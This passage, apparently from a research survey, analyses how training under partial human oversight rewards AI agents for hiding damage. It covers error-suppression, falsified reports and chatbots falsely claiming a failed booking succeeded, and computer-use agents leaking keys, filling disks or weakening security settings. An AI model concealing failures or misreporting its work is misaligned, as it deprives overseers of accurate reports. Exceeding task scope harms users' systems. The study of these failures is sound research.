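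The researchers then trained four smaller Qwen2.5 models on the visible reward. Before training, the models scored near the bottom on both measures, with no comparable gap between the two. Afterwards, the largest reached about 40 in visible reward and 25 in true score, although its training had not fully converged. By Gallego's figures, a model that always crossed the tile could not have a true score above 17, so this one must have avoided the tile in some episodes. The remaining 15-point gap is what one would expect if the model still crossed the tile in every unsupervised episode.

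Çağatan and Zhao attribute the failure to poor exploration, because the models found the short path at once and settled on it. A prompt that encouraged them to explore only delayed this. But more exploration of the visible reward could not have taught a model to avoid the tile when unsupervised, because the short path earns more in those episodes.

In an experiment by Gallego, a language model attempted a task several times, reviewed the results and wrote rules for its next attempts. One version received only the visible reward. The other also received a warning whenever an action incurred a penalty that the visible reward left out, which in this environment means crossing the tile unsupervised. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a median true score of 25 with warnings and 17 without, and one of its three runs with warnings reached the safe maximum of 41. Gemini 3 Flash reached 41 in all three runs with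 warnings, but its median was also 41 without them. Three runs per condition are too few to measure the benefit precisely.

### Side effects of current computer-use agents

Newer benchmarks test for damage that agents do on ordinary computers outside their tasks. *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), from XLANG Lab and collaborators, contains 108 long tasks in office programs, websites and specialised software, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours each. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of them.

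For some of the tasks, the researchers added checks for side effects that might not affect the task score. The checks cover leaked passwords or keys, damaged documents, a full disk, unsafe programs left running and weakened security settings, among other things. In one case, an agent uploaded a project to the code-sharing service GitLab, including a file that contained a secret key. In another, an agent noticed that only about 398 MB of disk space remained, downloaded 372 MB of audio anyway and filled the disk.

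The researchers describe such cases but give no overall rate for the checks. A separate analysis covers how GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 dealt with obstacles in all 108 tasks. GPT-5.5 bypassed the visible interface in 27 tasks and Opus 4.7 in 45, for instance by forcibly closing programs or changing system settings. GPT-5.5 also read hidden application data in 16 tasks and Opus 4.7 in 14. These methods are risky but don't always cause damage, so the figures don't measure how often side effects occur.

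Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, searched for damage more actively. Their system, AutoElicit, takes a harmless task from the original OSWorld benchmark and rewords it slightly, keeping it realistic and innocent. It runs the agent, checks whether any harm occurred and, if not, rewords the request again, up to ten times. In one example, an agent that had to set up a user account with restricted access turned on password logins for the whole system, which made every account easier to attack.

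The researchers started from 361 such rewordings of 66 tasks. For Claude 4.5 Haiku and OpenAI's Operator, the results cover only tasks that the agent had completed five times without harm as originally worded. The table gives the share of starting points from which AutoElicit eventually produced harm, with GPT-5 doing the rewording.

| Agent | Operating-system tasks | Tasks across several applications |
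|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 72.5% | 60.8% |
| Operator | 81.6% | 67.8% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus (60 starting points of each type) | 85.0% | 86.7% |

For Haiku, about a tenth of the starting points led to harm that the automatic evaluator rated high or critical. People who checked a sample of the flagged harms agreed with 79.5% of them, so the true rates are probably somewhat lower. These figures are also much higher than the rate a typical user would see, because the system searched for wordings that would go wrong. Some of the wordings also caused harm with other agents. Seven other agents each made three attempts at 117 wordings that people had verified, and between 35.0% and 53.8% of the wordings, depending on the agent, produced harm at least once.

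Many of the successful wordings did not state a limit. For example, a vague request to clean up led agents to delete too much. This resembles the rug that the designers overlooked. Jones and colleagues conclude that current agents do not reliably preserve data or keep changes within the scope of the request when nobody tells them to.

Both studies establish that capable agents damage things outside the visible task, but they don't establish that gaps in human feedback are the reason, because neither examined how the agents were trained. An agent might delete too much because its trainers never noticed similar deletions, because the request was ambiguous, or because its training included few tasks of that kind. To detect damage moving out of view, researchers would have to compare the unseen damage an agent does before and after it is trained with a penalty for the damage people can see.

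## When training rewards hiding damage

The robot goes to the back hall, where it scratches the boards, because the trainer already had a poor view of that area. It does nothing to hide the scratches. Suppose the robot can also pull a mat over any part of the rug it has just dirtied. This takes one step, and a trainer who checks the floor after each trip never sees the dirt. The witness probability, w, falls from 0.9 to zero, and the learned penalty falls with it.

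| Route | Steps | Learned penalty | Apparent cost | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living-room rug, left uncovered | 5 | 9 | 14 | 15 |
| Living-room rug, then covered | 6 | 0 | 6 | 16 |
| Varnished boards, back hall | 8 | 0.5 | 8.5 | 18 |
| Tiled passage | 14 | 0 | 14 | 14 |

The covered rug now appears to cost 6, less than any other route, but its true cost is 16. That is still less than the true cost of the boards, but the trainer occasionally caught a scratch on the boards and never objects to the covered rug.

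*Concealment* is behaviour that training has reinforced because it makes the trainer less likely to witness damage. Laying the mat qualifies because it neither moves the box nor removes the dirt, so the robot gains nothing from it except avoiding disapproval. If a blanket slides off the box and lands on the dirt, that is an accident, at least until the robot learns to repeat it. The robot can learn concealment without understanding what the trainer knows, just by trying the mat a few times and recording that no disapproval follows.

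The robot benefits from covering damage if doing so takes fewer steps than the penalty it removes, which is 10 times the drop in w. On the rug, covering the dirt would be better than leaving it in view if it took fewer than 9 steps, but if the mat took more than 3.5 steps, the robot would go back to using the boards. On the boards, covering a scratch is worth only half a step, so the robot would leave it uncovered. The incentive to conceal damage is therefore strongest where the trainer watches most closely.

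This calculation assumes that the trainer never wonders why there is a mat on the rug.

### What the trainer believes happened

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang and colleagues allow for a suspicious trainer. They analyse reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in the form Christiano and colleagues used, where people compare pairs of runs.

A run s is a sequence of states, and its *return* G(s) is the total reward it earns. The trainer sees only the observations O(s) that the run produces. From these they form a belief B(s′ | O(s)), which gives the probability that each possible run s′ is the one that took place. They judge the run by its expected return under this belief, called the *observation return*:

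G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′), summed over all runs s′.

The trainer prefers run s to run t with probability

P(s preferred to t) = σ(β[G_obs(s) − G_obs(t)]),

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) and β measures how reliably they choose the run that looks better. The standard algorithm uses the same formula with G in place of G_obs, because it assumes that the trainer saw everything. When it works backwards from the trainer's choices, it therefore recovers G_obs, up to a constant, and treats it as the true return. The agent then looks for the policy π with the highest average observation return, J_obs(π), although its designers wanted the highest average true return, J(π). *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) derives the same outcome for RLHF without safeguards.

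Suppose the back hall of the house is locked, and the trainer can clearly see the rug and the tiles. When they find a mat on the rug, they assign probability p to there being dirt under it. The covered run has a true return of −16 and an observation return of −(6 + 10p), so it looks better than the tiles, at −14, whenever p is below 0.8. A trainer who thinks there is a 50% chance that the mat hides dirt would still reward the robot for laying it.

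### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

A trainer can think too well or too badly of a run. Lang and colleagues define an overestimation error and an underestimation error:

E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))

E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s)).

Ē⁺(π) and Ē⁻(π) are the averages of these over the runs that a policy π produces. The two failures are defined relative to a reference policy, which here is the truly best policy.

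- A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it has a higher Ē⁺ than the reference and also a higher J_obs. The trainer overestimates it more, and it looks better to them.
- A policy shows *overjustification* if it has a lower Ē⁻ than the reference and also a lower J. The trainer underestimates it less, but the agent gives up real value to achieve this.

With p = 0.5, the covered rug has an overestimation error of 5 and an observation return of −11. The tiles have an error of zero and a return of −14, so laying the mat is deceptive inflation. To illustrate overjustification, Lang and colleagues describe a doctoral student who meets an advisor for an hour a week. The student could report last week's work in 15 minutes but spends the whole hour on it. The advisor is better informed, but the meeting is less useful because no time is left to plan the next steps.

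Both definitions depend on how a policy affects the trainer's estimates and not on intention, so they apply equally to a robot with no concept of a trainer.

### Why at least one of the failures must occur

The main result, Theorem 4.5, assumes that each state always produces the same observation. If a policy π* is best under J but not J_obs, and a policy π_obs is best under J_obs but not J, then π_obs shows deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to π*.

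The proof starts from the fact that, for any run, the two errors differ by exactly the amount that the trainer misjudges it: E⁺(s) − E⁻(s) = G_obs(s) − G(s). Averaging over a policy's runs gives

Ē⁺(π) − Ē⁻(π) = J_obs(π) − J(π).

By assumption, π_obs looks better than π* and is really worse, so its J_obs is higher and its J is lower. The gap J_obs − J is therefore larger for π_obs than for π*. Substituting the errors for the gaps and rearranging gives

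[Ē⁺(π_obs) − Ē⁺(π*)] + [Ē⁻(π*) − Ē⁻(π_obs)] > 0.

Because the two brackets have a positive sum, at least one of them must be positive. If the first is positive, π_obs has a higher overestimation error and looks better, which is deceptive inflation. If the second is positive, π_obs has a lower underestimation error and is actually worse, which is overjustification.

*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) builds on this result for agents whose evaluators don't have time to assess a whole run.

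### Installing software with the errors suppressed

Lang and colleagues work through an example in which an agent installs software and the trainer reads the log. The agent first installs the drivers for a graphics card, for a reward of 1. It can then stop or try to install CUDA, a package that needs those drivers. Success adds 10 to the reward and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also suppress error messages during the installation, so that a failure leaves no trace in the log. The trainer dislikes hidden failures, so these subtract an extra r.

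If the log shows the drivers but doesn't mention CUDA, the agent may have stopped, for a return of 1, or it may have failed and hidden the error, for a return of −4 − r. The trainer gives the hidden failure a probability p_H, so the observation return is 1 − p_H(5 + r). A failure that appears in the log has a return of −4. Hiding it looks better whenever

1 − p_H(5 + r) > −4, which means p_H < 5 / (5 + r).

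With r = 1, training stops favoring suppression only if the trainer is more than 83% sure that a silent log means a hidden failure. With r = 20, anything above 20% is enough, because each suspected failure then counts much more heavily against the silent log.

The table gives the averages when the installation succeeds half the time, r is 1 and p_H is 0.5.

| Policy | True return, J | Apparent return, J_obs | Overestimation | Underestimation |
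|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 | 0 | 3 |
| Install CUDA, errors visible | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Install CUDA, errors suppressed | 3 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

Training selects the last policy, which shows deceptive inflation relative to the honest installation. If p_H rises above 0.83, training selects the honest installation.

More suspicion does not always help. When the installation succeeds less than a third of the time, the agent should stop after the drivers. Suppose the chance of success is 10% and the trainer is highly suspicious, with p_H = 0.9. Stopping has a true return of 1 but looks like −4.4 to the trainer, who takes the silent log as a sign of a hidden failure. An open attempt has both a true and an apparent return of −2.5, so the agent engages in overjustification, making a futile attempt to show that it has nothing to hide. If the trainer were less suspicious,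 the agent would suppress the errors instead. No value of p_H makes stopping look best, because stopping always produces the suspicious log, while suppression produces it only when the installation fails.

In a second example, the default settings log only errors, so a successful installation of the package NumPy leaves no message. If the trainer assumes that silence means success, the agent learns to skip the installation, because skipping it looks the same as a quiet success and carries no risk of a visible failure. If the trainer assumes that silence means the agent skipped the installation, the agent learns to produce a long log that the trainer would rather not read. Training never selects the quiet installation, even though it is the best option.

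Lang and colleagues also ran the software examples as small simulations with a synthetic trainer. When they varied the trainer's suspicion and the extra penalty r in the CUDA example, the agent switched from suppressing errors to leaving them visible exactly where the formula predicted. This confirms the algebra but can't establish how suspicious real people are.

### From comparisons to single approvals

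Approval-based training usually asks the trainer to judge one action or run at a time. The theorem is about comparisons, but its proof doesn't use them and applies to any method that ends up maximising J_obs. Suppose the trainer says "good" with probability σ(β[G_obs(s) − c]), where c is the standard they expect. An algorithm can recover G_obs from the approval rates as before, so the theorem carries over.

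This result may not carry over if the algorithm uses the approval rate itself as the reward. If outcomes were certain, the ranking of runs would stay the same, because a run that looks better gets more approval. But σ flattens at both ends, so a run that looks superb gets little more approval than one that looks good. An agent choosing between uncertain outcomes could therefore settle on a policy that doesn't maximise J_obs.

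The household robot that records silence as a penalty of zero fits the framework. It behaves as though its trainer assumed that every floor without visible damage was undamaged. Such a trainer can miss damage but never imagines any, so the underestimation error is zero for every route. Overjustification requires lowering that error, so it can't occur here. If the robot prefers a worse route because of what the trainer missed, the failure must be deceptive inflation.

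By that standard, a robot that scratches the back-hall boards without covering anything also shows deceptive inflation. Its overestimation error is 9.5, compared with zero for the tiles, and its apparent return is −8.5, compared with −14. Deceptive inflation is therefore broader than concealment, since it includes damage that has only been moved to where the trainer seldom looks.

Whether the robot benefits from hiding damage also depends on when the trainer gives approval. If the trainer objects while the robot is still pushing the box across the rug, the disapproval applies to the push, and covering the damage with a mat afterwards doesn't remove it. If the trainer answers questions about sampled state–action pairs, the mat doesn't change the answer about the push. The mat helps the robot when the trainer judges a whole run by what they find at the end, which is often the only practical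 way to judge a long task.

### Limits of the theorem

The theorem needs fixed observations because the algorithm has to infer G_obs from the trainer's choices. If the trainer sees the rug on some trips and not on others, the observed choice rates average over different views, and the algorithm can't recover the average observation return from them in the same way. A designer could treat the trainer's gaze as part of the state, but the model would then assume that the agent can see where the trainer is looking. The household robot avoids this difficulty because it averages recorded penalties and doesn't need to invert σ.

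Lang and colleagues also assume unlimited data and perfect optimisation. With limited data, the robot may never try the mat, so training would not reinforce using it. They describe what training rewards in the long run, which may differ from what an agent learns in practice.

The trainer in the model also doesn't know the agent's policy. If they knew it exactly and reasoned perfectly about the environment, J_obs would equal J and the problem would disappear. A trainer who knew that the robot lays the mat only over dirt would know that every mat covered a dirty patch. Lang and colleagues consider this case unrealistic. A trainer who learns from experience might come close for a while, but they would have to adjust their suspicion as the agent's behavior changed. Once the agent no longer suppressed errors, a silent log would again suggest that it had simply stopped. The trainer would become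 less suspicious, and training would start to reward suppression again.

Lang and colleagues agree that people don't make choices according to the formula with σ, but they give an example in which no other rule would help. An agent has three options, a, b and c. Option c is the best, but it occasionally produces the outcome of a. Its usual outcome looks identical to b's to the trainer. If the trainer rates that shared appearance above the outcome of a, the agent picks b, which produces it every time. If they rate it below, the agent picks a. The agent never picks c, because the trainer's ratings can depend only on what they see.

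The theorem does not establish that partial observability always leads to deception. Training may select the truly best policy, as it does in the CUDA example when the installation is likely to succeed and the trainer is suspicious enough. When training goes wrong, the failure may be overjustification alone, and the theorem does not quantify the loss. A false impression does not always indicate a bad choice either, since in another of the paper's examples the best available action looks better than it is.

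Lang and colleagues also assume that the trainer's observations depend only on the state of the environment. They leave out agents that tell the trainer how things went, although they mention that a system could manage someone's assets and falsely assure the owner that the assets are growing.

### An agent that can falsify the evidence

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) describes a November 2026 simulation in which an agent has direct control over the evidence. People in a small world ask for water, and the agent has two steps to serve each request. It can fetch water or do a task of its own, which earns far more reward. Missing a deadline or giving anyone poisoned water counts as harm. The agent learns how acceptable each action is, from 0 to 1, and a filter blocks actions that score below 0.5 whenever a better one is available.

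Balogh then added an action called "hide". It gives as much reward as the highest-reward version of the agent's own task, delays help by a step, and falsifies what a witness observes. In one version, the report on hiding always reads "fine". In the other, the person waiting disappears from view one step before the deadline, so nobody records the missed request.

| | Agent trained on reports | Agent trained on people's actual state |
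|---|---|---|
| Acceptability of hiding when it harms someone | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Real harm per step | 0.264 | 0.012 |
| Reported harm per step | 0.000 | – |

The agent trained on reports hid on nearly every step. Someone was waiting in only about half of those steps, so much of the hiding concealed nothing. The real harm was still 22 times the unavoidable level of about 0.012. Some harm is unavoidable in this world because the agent sometimes starts with poisoned water and too little time to replace it. The second agent's harm stayed at the unavoidable level. It never hid when hiding would cause harm, though it was still free to hide at other times.

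Contrary to Balogh's expectation, it made no difference whether an agent learned what was acceptable before or after hiding became available. In both orders, the agent trained on reports went wrong and the other agent was unaffected.

The second agent's success depends on information that a household trainer rarely has. Its fixed definition of harm applies to changes in people's actual state, so a request that disappears without relief counts as a missed deadline whether or not anyone recorded one. The equivalent rule in the house would count a rug that disappears from view as dirty. The robot would then calculate a penalty of 16 for the covered route, and using the mat would waste a step. Balogh notes that this defence fails if an agent can fake the relief itself.

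The trial also changed both the method and the source of information, so some of the difference between the agents could come from the method. The first agent learned from labels, while the second calculated acceptability from a model of the world that already included all the ordinary actions. The trial's world is also tiny, with a handful of people and actions, and Balogh wrote the hiding action into it by hand. An agent in a richer environment would have to discover such an action before training could reinforce it.

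### Chatbots trained on users' ratings

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models discover such behaviour themselves. The researchers started with a chatbot based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. A language model played the user and rated each conversation individually. The researchers trained the chatbot towards conversations with especially positive ratings and away from those with especially negative ones, then repeated the process with the updated chatbot until the ratings stopped improving.

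In one of four settings, a user asked a chatbot for help with a booking, and the booking tool returned an error. The user could read the chatbot's messages but could not see its attempts to book, and tended to rate it badly when it mentioned the error. During training, the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded instead of mentioning the error. It also sometimes discouraged the user from travelling or carried on as if it had never tried to book. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training across the settings, and larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family produced similar results.

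This closely matches the installation example. Users give an honest report of failure a bad rating, and a user who isn't suspicious enough rewards one that hides the failure. The chatbot also writes most of what the user sees, the possibility that Lang and colleagues left out.

The other settings provide less evidence about unseen damage. In one, users who wanted to do something harmful approved of a chatbot that encouraged them. These users could read the bad advice and liked it, so nothing was hidden from them. When only 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise them and behaved properly with everyone else, so sampling conversations could miss the bad behaviour. It also showed no change from the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

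Williams and colleagues also tried having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, this stopped the chatbot from learning to falsely claim that a booking had succeeded, but it learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to detect. Mixing in ordinary safety data had little effect on harmful behaviour in the setting where users sought encouragement, even when it made up 75% of the total.

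All the users were simulated, with prompts chosen to make them easy to exploit. The researchers argue only that some real users would give similar ratings. The experiments show that a model can find and learn these behaviours from single approvals, but they don't measure how often deployed systems do so.

### A disputed experiment with human evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. For the question-answering model, they tried two reward models, one fitted to human judgments of similar answers and one to general preferences between chatbots. Programs earned their reward automatically by passing the two easiest tests for the problem. The researchers had noticed that people checking code mostly wrote simple tests.

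They then asked 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge outputs from before and after training, without saying which was which. Readers had three minutes per answer and programmers ten minutes per program. Training raised the approval rate by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points but barely made the outputs more correct. The table gives the share of wrong outputs that people accepted as correct.

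| Task and reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from judgments of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward from general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward from two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the models' wrong answers had more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. Their wrong programs were harder to read and more often passed the tests that evaluators wrote. The evaluators could see every output in full, so the difficulty was recognising errors in the time available. In the terms used for the household trainer, w was still well below 1 even though the errors were in view.

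In December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll challenged these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs had made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected the problems in one experiment, they found no support for the original claims. In a LessWrong post of the same title, they call this evidence "not comprehensive" because they re-ran only one setting.

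If the critics are right about the bugs, the evaluators still made real mistakes, but they were judging outputs from a faulty training process. The figures would then be weak evidence about whether ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. The critique also removes some support from Williams and colleagues, who had cited the study with real evaluators as a reason to trust their own simulations. Carroll worked on both those simulations and the critique. The critique distinguishes paid annotators from users and does not challenge the findings about user feedback.

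*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) examines whether training makes a model's honesty depend on what it expects to be rewarded for. It compares an early and a late version of a model from the same reinforcement learning run. Researchers led some copies of each version to believe that the grader rewarded finishing the task while the organisation's leaders wanted honesty, and led other copies to believe the reverse. The early version broke an explicit promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The gap was much larger in the late version, where the rate fell to 9% among copies that believed the grader rewarded honesty. A separate test of whether the model would falsify a log showed the same pattern.

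These beliefs were about what the grader wanted. The experiment supports the idea that further training can tie dishonesty more closely to expected reward, but it did not vary what the grader could see. A test of concealment would have to do so and measure whether the model did more damage where the grader could not see it.

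## What can be learned when the trainer's view is known

Most of the failures described so far arise because the learning method assumes the trainer is judging what really happened. A method could instead assume the trainer is judging what they believe happened. Lang and Forré, in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, apply this to the simulated robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object. If the designers know that an approving evaluator believed the hand was holding the object, they can conclude that the evaluator likes grasping. They can then reward real grasps instead of the misleading pose.

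### Robots that take the teacher's perspective

In 2006, Cynthia Breazeal and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab described how a robot called Leonardo could learn from ambiguous demonstrations by taking the teacher's visual perspective. The robot kept one model of the world based on its own sensors and another of what the teacher could see. Suppose a teacher switches on every light except one that a barrier hides from them. The teacher probably wants all the lights on, but a robot that ignores the barrier could conclude that the hidden light should stay off.

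By 2009, the group had extended the approach to people with false beliefs. If someone looks in the wrong box for a snack that another person has moved, the robot can use where they think the snack is to work out which one they want.

These robots inferred goals from what people did, but the same reasoning applies to approval. If the trainer says "good" after hearing the box arrive, a robot that knew the trainer couldn't see the back hall would apply the approval to the delivery and draw no conclusion about the floor. This keeps the robot from wrongly inferring that the floor penalty is zero, but the robot still doesn't learn what the penalty should be.

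### What feedback can reveal at best

*When Your AIs Deceive You* works out how much the trainer's feedback can reveal in the most favourable case, where the designer knows exactly what the trainer believes after every observation and has unlimited comparisons between runs. The result uses two matrices, Γ and B.

The matrix Γ converts the list of rewards R into the return of every possible run, G = Γ·R. It has a row for each run and a column for each state, and each entry is the number of times that run visits that state, with later visits discounted.

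B is a table of the trainer's beliefs from the previous section, with a row for each possible observation and a column for each run. The probabilities in each row add up to 1. The product B·G lists the observation returns, which are the trainer's estimates. The trainer's choices depend on G only through these estimates.

Some changes to G do not affect the list. These changes form the *kernel* of B, written ker B, and average to zero under each of the trainer's beliefs. The *image* of Γ, written im Γ, is the set of return functions that some assignment of rewards to states could produce. Their overlap, ker B ∩ im Γ, is the *ambiguity*, which contains the differences between return functions that no amount of the trainer's feedback could reveal.

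Theorem 5.2 of the paper states that a return function G̃ fits all the trainer's choices if and only if

G̃ = G + G′ + c,

where G is the true return function, G′ is in ker B ∩ im Γ, and c is a constant. The constant does no harm because it adds the same amount to every run. If the ambiguity contains only zero, the feedback therefore settles everything that matters for choosing a policy.

The probability that the trainer prefers one observation to another depends only on the difference between their values in B·G, and each difference gives a different probability. Two return functions G and G̃ therefore produce the same choice probabilities only if B·G̃ equals B·G plus a constant c. Every row of B sums to 1, so adding c to all the returns adds c to all the trainer's estimates. Subtracting c from every entry of G̃ − G therefore leaves a vector in ker B. This vector must also be in im Γ, because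 both return functions come from rewards.

### The boards or the mat

Suppose the back hall has bare boards on one side and a protective mat on the other. Pushing the box over the boards does 10 units of damage, and pushing it over the mat does none. The trainer hears the box go down the hall but can't tell which side it is on, and thinks there is a 0.3 chance that it is on the boards. If the trainer grades each trip by its expected damage, a trip over the boards and a trip over the mat both get a disapproval of 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 0 = 3.

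A robot that knows the trainer's belief can conclude only that

0.3 × (penalty for boards) + 0.7 × (penalty for mat) = 3.

Many pairs of penalties satisfy this equation, including the three below.

| Penalty for boards | Penalty for mat | Expected disapproval | Trip to avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 3 | Boards |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | Neither in particular |
| 0 | 4.3 | 3 | Mat |

Here B has a single row, (0.3, 0.7), and its kernel consists of all multiples of (7, −3). Subtracting 7 from the boards' penalty and adding 3 to the mat's therefore leaves the expected disapproval unchanged. Since the boards and the mat can have any rewards, im Γ rules out none of these changes. More trips would not help determine the two penalties, because each trip would produce another 3.

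A robot that ignored the trainer's view would record a penalty of 3 for each trip and treat them alike. A robot that took the view into account could settle on any pair in the table, and if it settled on the last one, it would always choose the boards. *When Your AIs Deceive You* includes a similar case where a return function that fits the feedback leads to a worse policy than the standard method.

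The paper suggests studying methods that act conservatively when several return functions fit. In the house, penalties can't be negative, so the mat's penalty is at most 4.3 and the boards' at most 10. If both hall trips take 8 steps, the steps and penalty add up to at most 12.3 for the mat and 18 for the boards, compared with 14 for the tiled passage. A robot that minimises its worst possible total would take the mat, which is the right choice. If the trainer had put the chance of the boards at 0.7, the disapproval would be 7 and the mat's penalty could be as high as 23. The cautious robot would then take the tiles, which wastes six steps but does no damage.

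### When other runs resolve the ambiguity

If the trainer's view is fixed and two runs look the same, B has fewer rows than columns, so its kernel contains nonzero vectors. The ambiguity then disappears only if im Γ contains none of these vectors. This is the case in the NumPy example from the previous section, where the log is the same whether the agent installed NumPy quietly or stopped after installing Python.

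Let doing nothing be worth 0. On this scale, the trainer's choices reveal that an immediate failed attempt to install NumPy is worth −1, while installing Python and then visibly failing to install NumPy is worth 0. Installing Python must therefore add 1, so stopping after it is worth 1. If the trainer thinks there is a 0.9 chance that the silent log means success, their choices give this log a value of 5.5. The value v of a quiet success must satisfy

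0.9v + 0.1 × 1 = 5.5,

so v = 6. The learner has worked out the values of two runs that the trainer could never tell apart.

This doesn't work in the CUDA example. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, and no other run shows how the two outcomes differ in value. As with the boards and the mat, the feedback determines only the average of the two values, weighted by how likely the trainer thinks each outcome is. A reward function that greatly favours success with the errors suppressed fits the feedback perfectly, and an agent trained on it would learn to hide its failures.

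The paper also considers a learner that is told how likely each observation was, but not what the trainer saw on a particular run. Even when the trainer's view is noisy, the feedback can still determine the returns, provided that the noise can in principle be undone mathematically and that the trainer reasons by Bayes' rule and considers every run possible. In the house, a dim light that sometimes makes one floor look like another could therefore leave less ambiguity than a wall that always hides the same two floors.

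### A proof of concept

Lang and colleagues tested the idea on these software tasks with a simulated trainer. They gave the learning method the trainer's exact beliefs and choice probabilities for all 28 pairs of runs, and trained it ten times in each case. The standard method received the same choices but assumed the trainer had seen everything.

| Task and chance of success | Trainer's belief about a silent log | Standard method | Method that knows the belief | Did knowing the belief give the best policy? |
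|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% chance of a hidden failure | Installs, errors suppressed | Installs, errors suppressed | No |
| CUDA, 10% | 90% chance of a hidden failure | Installs, errors visible | Stops after the drivers | Yes |
| NumPy, 50% | 90% chance of a quiet success | Stops after Python | Installs, default log | Yes |
| NumPy, 50% | 10% chance of a quiet success | Installs, long log | Installs, default log | Yes |

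The standard method failed in all four cases, and knowing the trainer's beliefs fixed three of them. The theorem guarantees only the two NumPy results. The theory predicts that some ambiguity remains in both CUDA cases, and the researchers attribute the success in the second to luck.

In the successful CUDA case, the method accounted for the trainer's suspicion and selected stopping after the drivers, even though this looks bad to the trainer. This is useful if the belief model is right, but it also means that the agent overrides what the trainer appears to want. The experiment tested the calculation under ideal conditions, but not whether a designer could find out what a real trainer believes.

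### If the belief model is slightly wrong

Theorem 5.4 of the same paper covers small errors in the belief matrix. Suppose there is no ambiguity, and the designer uses B + Δ instead of B, where the size of the error Δ is at most some sufficiently small ρ. The learner chooses the returns G̃ that come closest to reproducing the trainer's estimates. Then

‖G̃ − G‖ ≤ ρ × ‖G‖ × Q,

where ‖·‖ measures overall size. Q is a degree-5 polynomial in two quantities that describe how much B stretches or shrinks differences between returns. A small enough error in the beliefs therefore causes only a small error in the returns, and Lang and colleagues derive a limit on how much worse the resulting policy can be.

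The word "small" matters because Q can be very large. Suppose the robot already knows that the mat is harmless, so it can find the boards' penalty by dividing the disapproval by the trainer's belief. If the disapproval is 3 and the trainer's actual belief is 0.3, a designer who estimates the belief at 0.33 gets a penalty of 9.1 instead of 10. If the actual belief is 0.03, the disapproval is 0.3, and overestimating the belief by the same 0.03 halves the calculated penalty to 5. Dividing by a small witness probability causes the same problem.

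The theorem also does not help when some ambiguity remains. In the boards-or-mat case, correcting the designer's estimate of the trainer's belief would replace one line of possible penalties with another.

### Beliefs about features

Nobody who watches a robot for an hour forms a probability for every possible sequence of events. Lang and Forré therefore assume that people think in terms of *features*, such as whether a floor got scratched or whether a program contains a security flaw. Their model of the evaluator has four parts:

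- the set of features the evaluator cares about
- how strongly each feature is really present in each run
- how strongly the evaluator believes each feature is present after each observation
- any restrictions on how the evaluator might value the features.

The return of a run is the sum of its real feature strengths, each multiplied by the value the evaluator places on that feature. The evaluator's feedback is the same sum with believed strengths in place of real ones. If the designer knows the model of the evaluator's beliefs, they can work out the values from the feedback and apply them to what really happened.

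The remaining ambiguity consists of changes to the values that obey the restrictions and alter some run's return without altering any feedback (Proposition 2.7). The theory assumes numerical scores instead of comparisons, so there is no unknown additive constant. The ambiguity disappears if the real features of every run can be written as a weighted sum of the features the evaluator believes are present after various observations. This condition can hold even if the evaluator is wrong about many individual runs.

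In one of the paper's examples, an evaluator scores four blocks of code and cares about security flaws, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. One block has a security flaw, but the evaluator misses it and believes that none of the blocks has one. The learner therefore can't tell from the scores how the evaluator values security flaws, and a return function that rewards them fits the scores as well as the true one. If a fifth block is added with a security flaw that the evaluator recognises, the learner can work out how much the evaluator dislikes such flaws and apply this to the block where they missed one.

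The same reasoning would protect the back hall if the living room also had varnished boards. The trainer disapproves of a scratch they see in the living room, and the robot learns how bad a scratch is and applies the full penalty in the hall. Under the usual method, trips through the hall that drew no disapproval would dilute that penalty, but they would not here because the model records that the trainer believed the hall floor was undamaged.

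This depends on assuming that a scratch is equally bad in both rooms. A more formal example in the paper shows how much such assumptions can help. A hand moves around a two-by-two grid and can press a button, while the evaluator watches from below and can't tell how high anything is. The feedback leaves some ambiguity if pressing the button could have a different value in every arrangement, but none if rotating or reflecting the scene never changes its value.

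### What the belief model has to get right

A designer can't list everything a real person cares about, let alone everything they believe. Lang and Forré therefore look for a model that *covers* the true one, which means it can reproduce every combination of returns and feedback that the true model allows. If a covering model has no ambiguity, the designer can use it to find the correct returns without knowing the true model (Theorem 3.2). But its ambiguity is always at least as large as the true model's, so making a model more flexible to be sure it covers the evaluator can make it too ambiguous for the designer to learn anything about the returns from the feedback.

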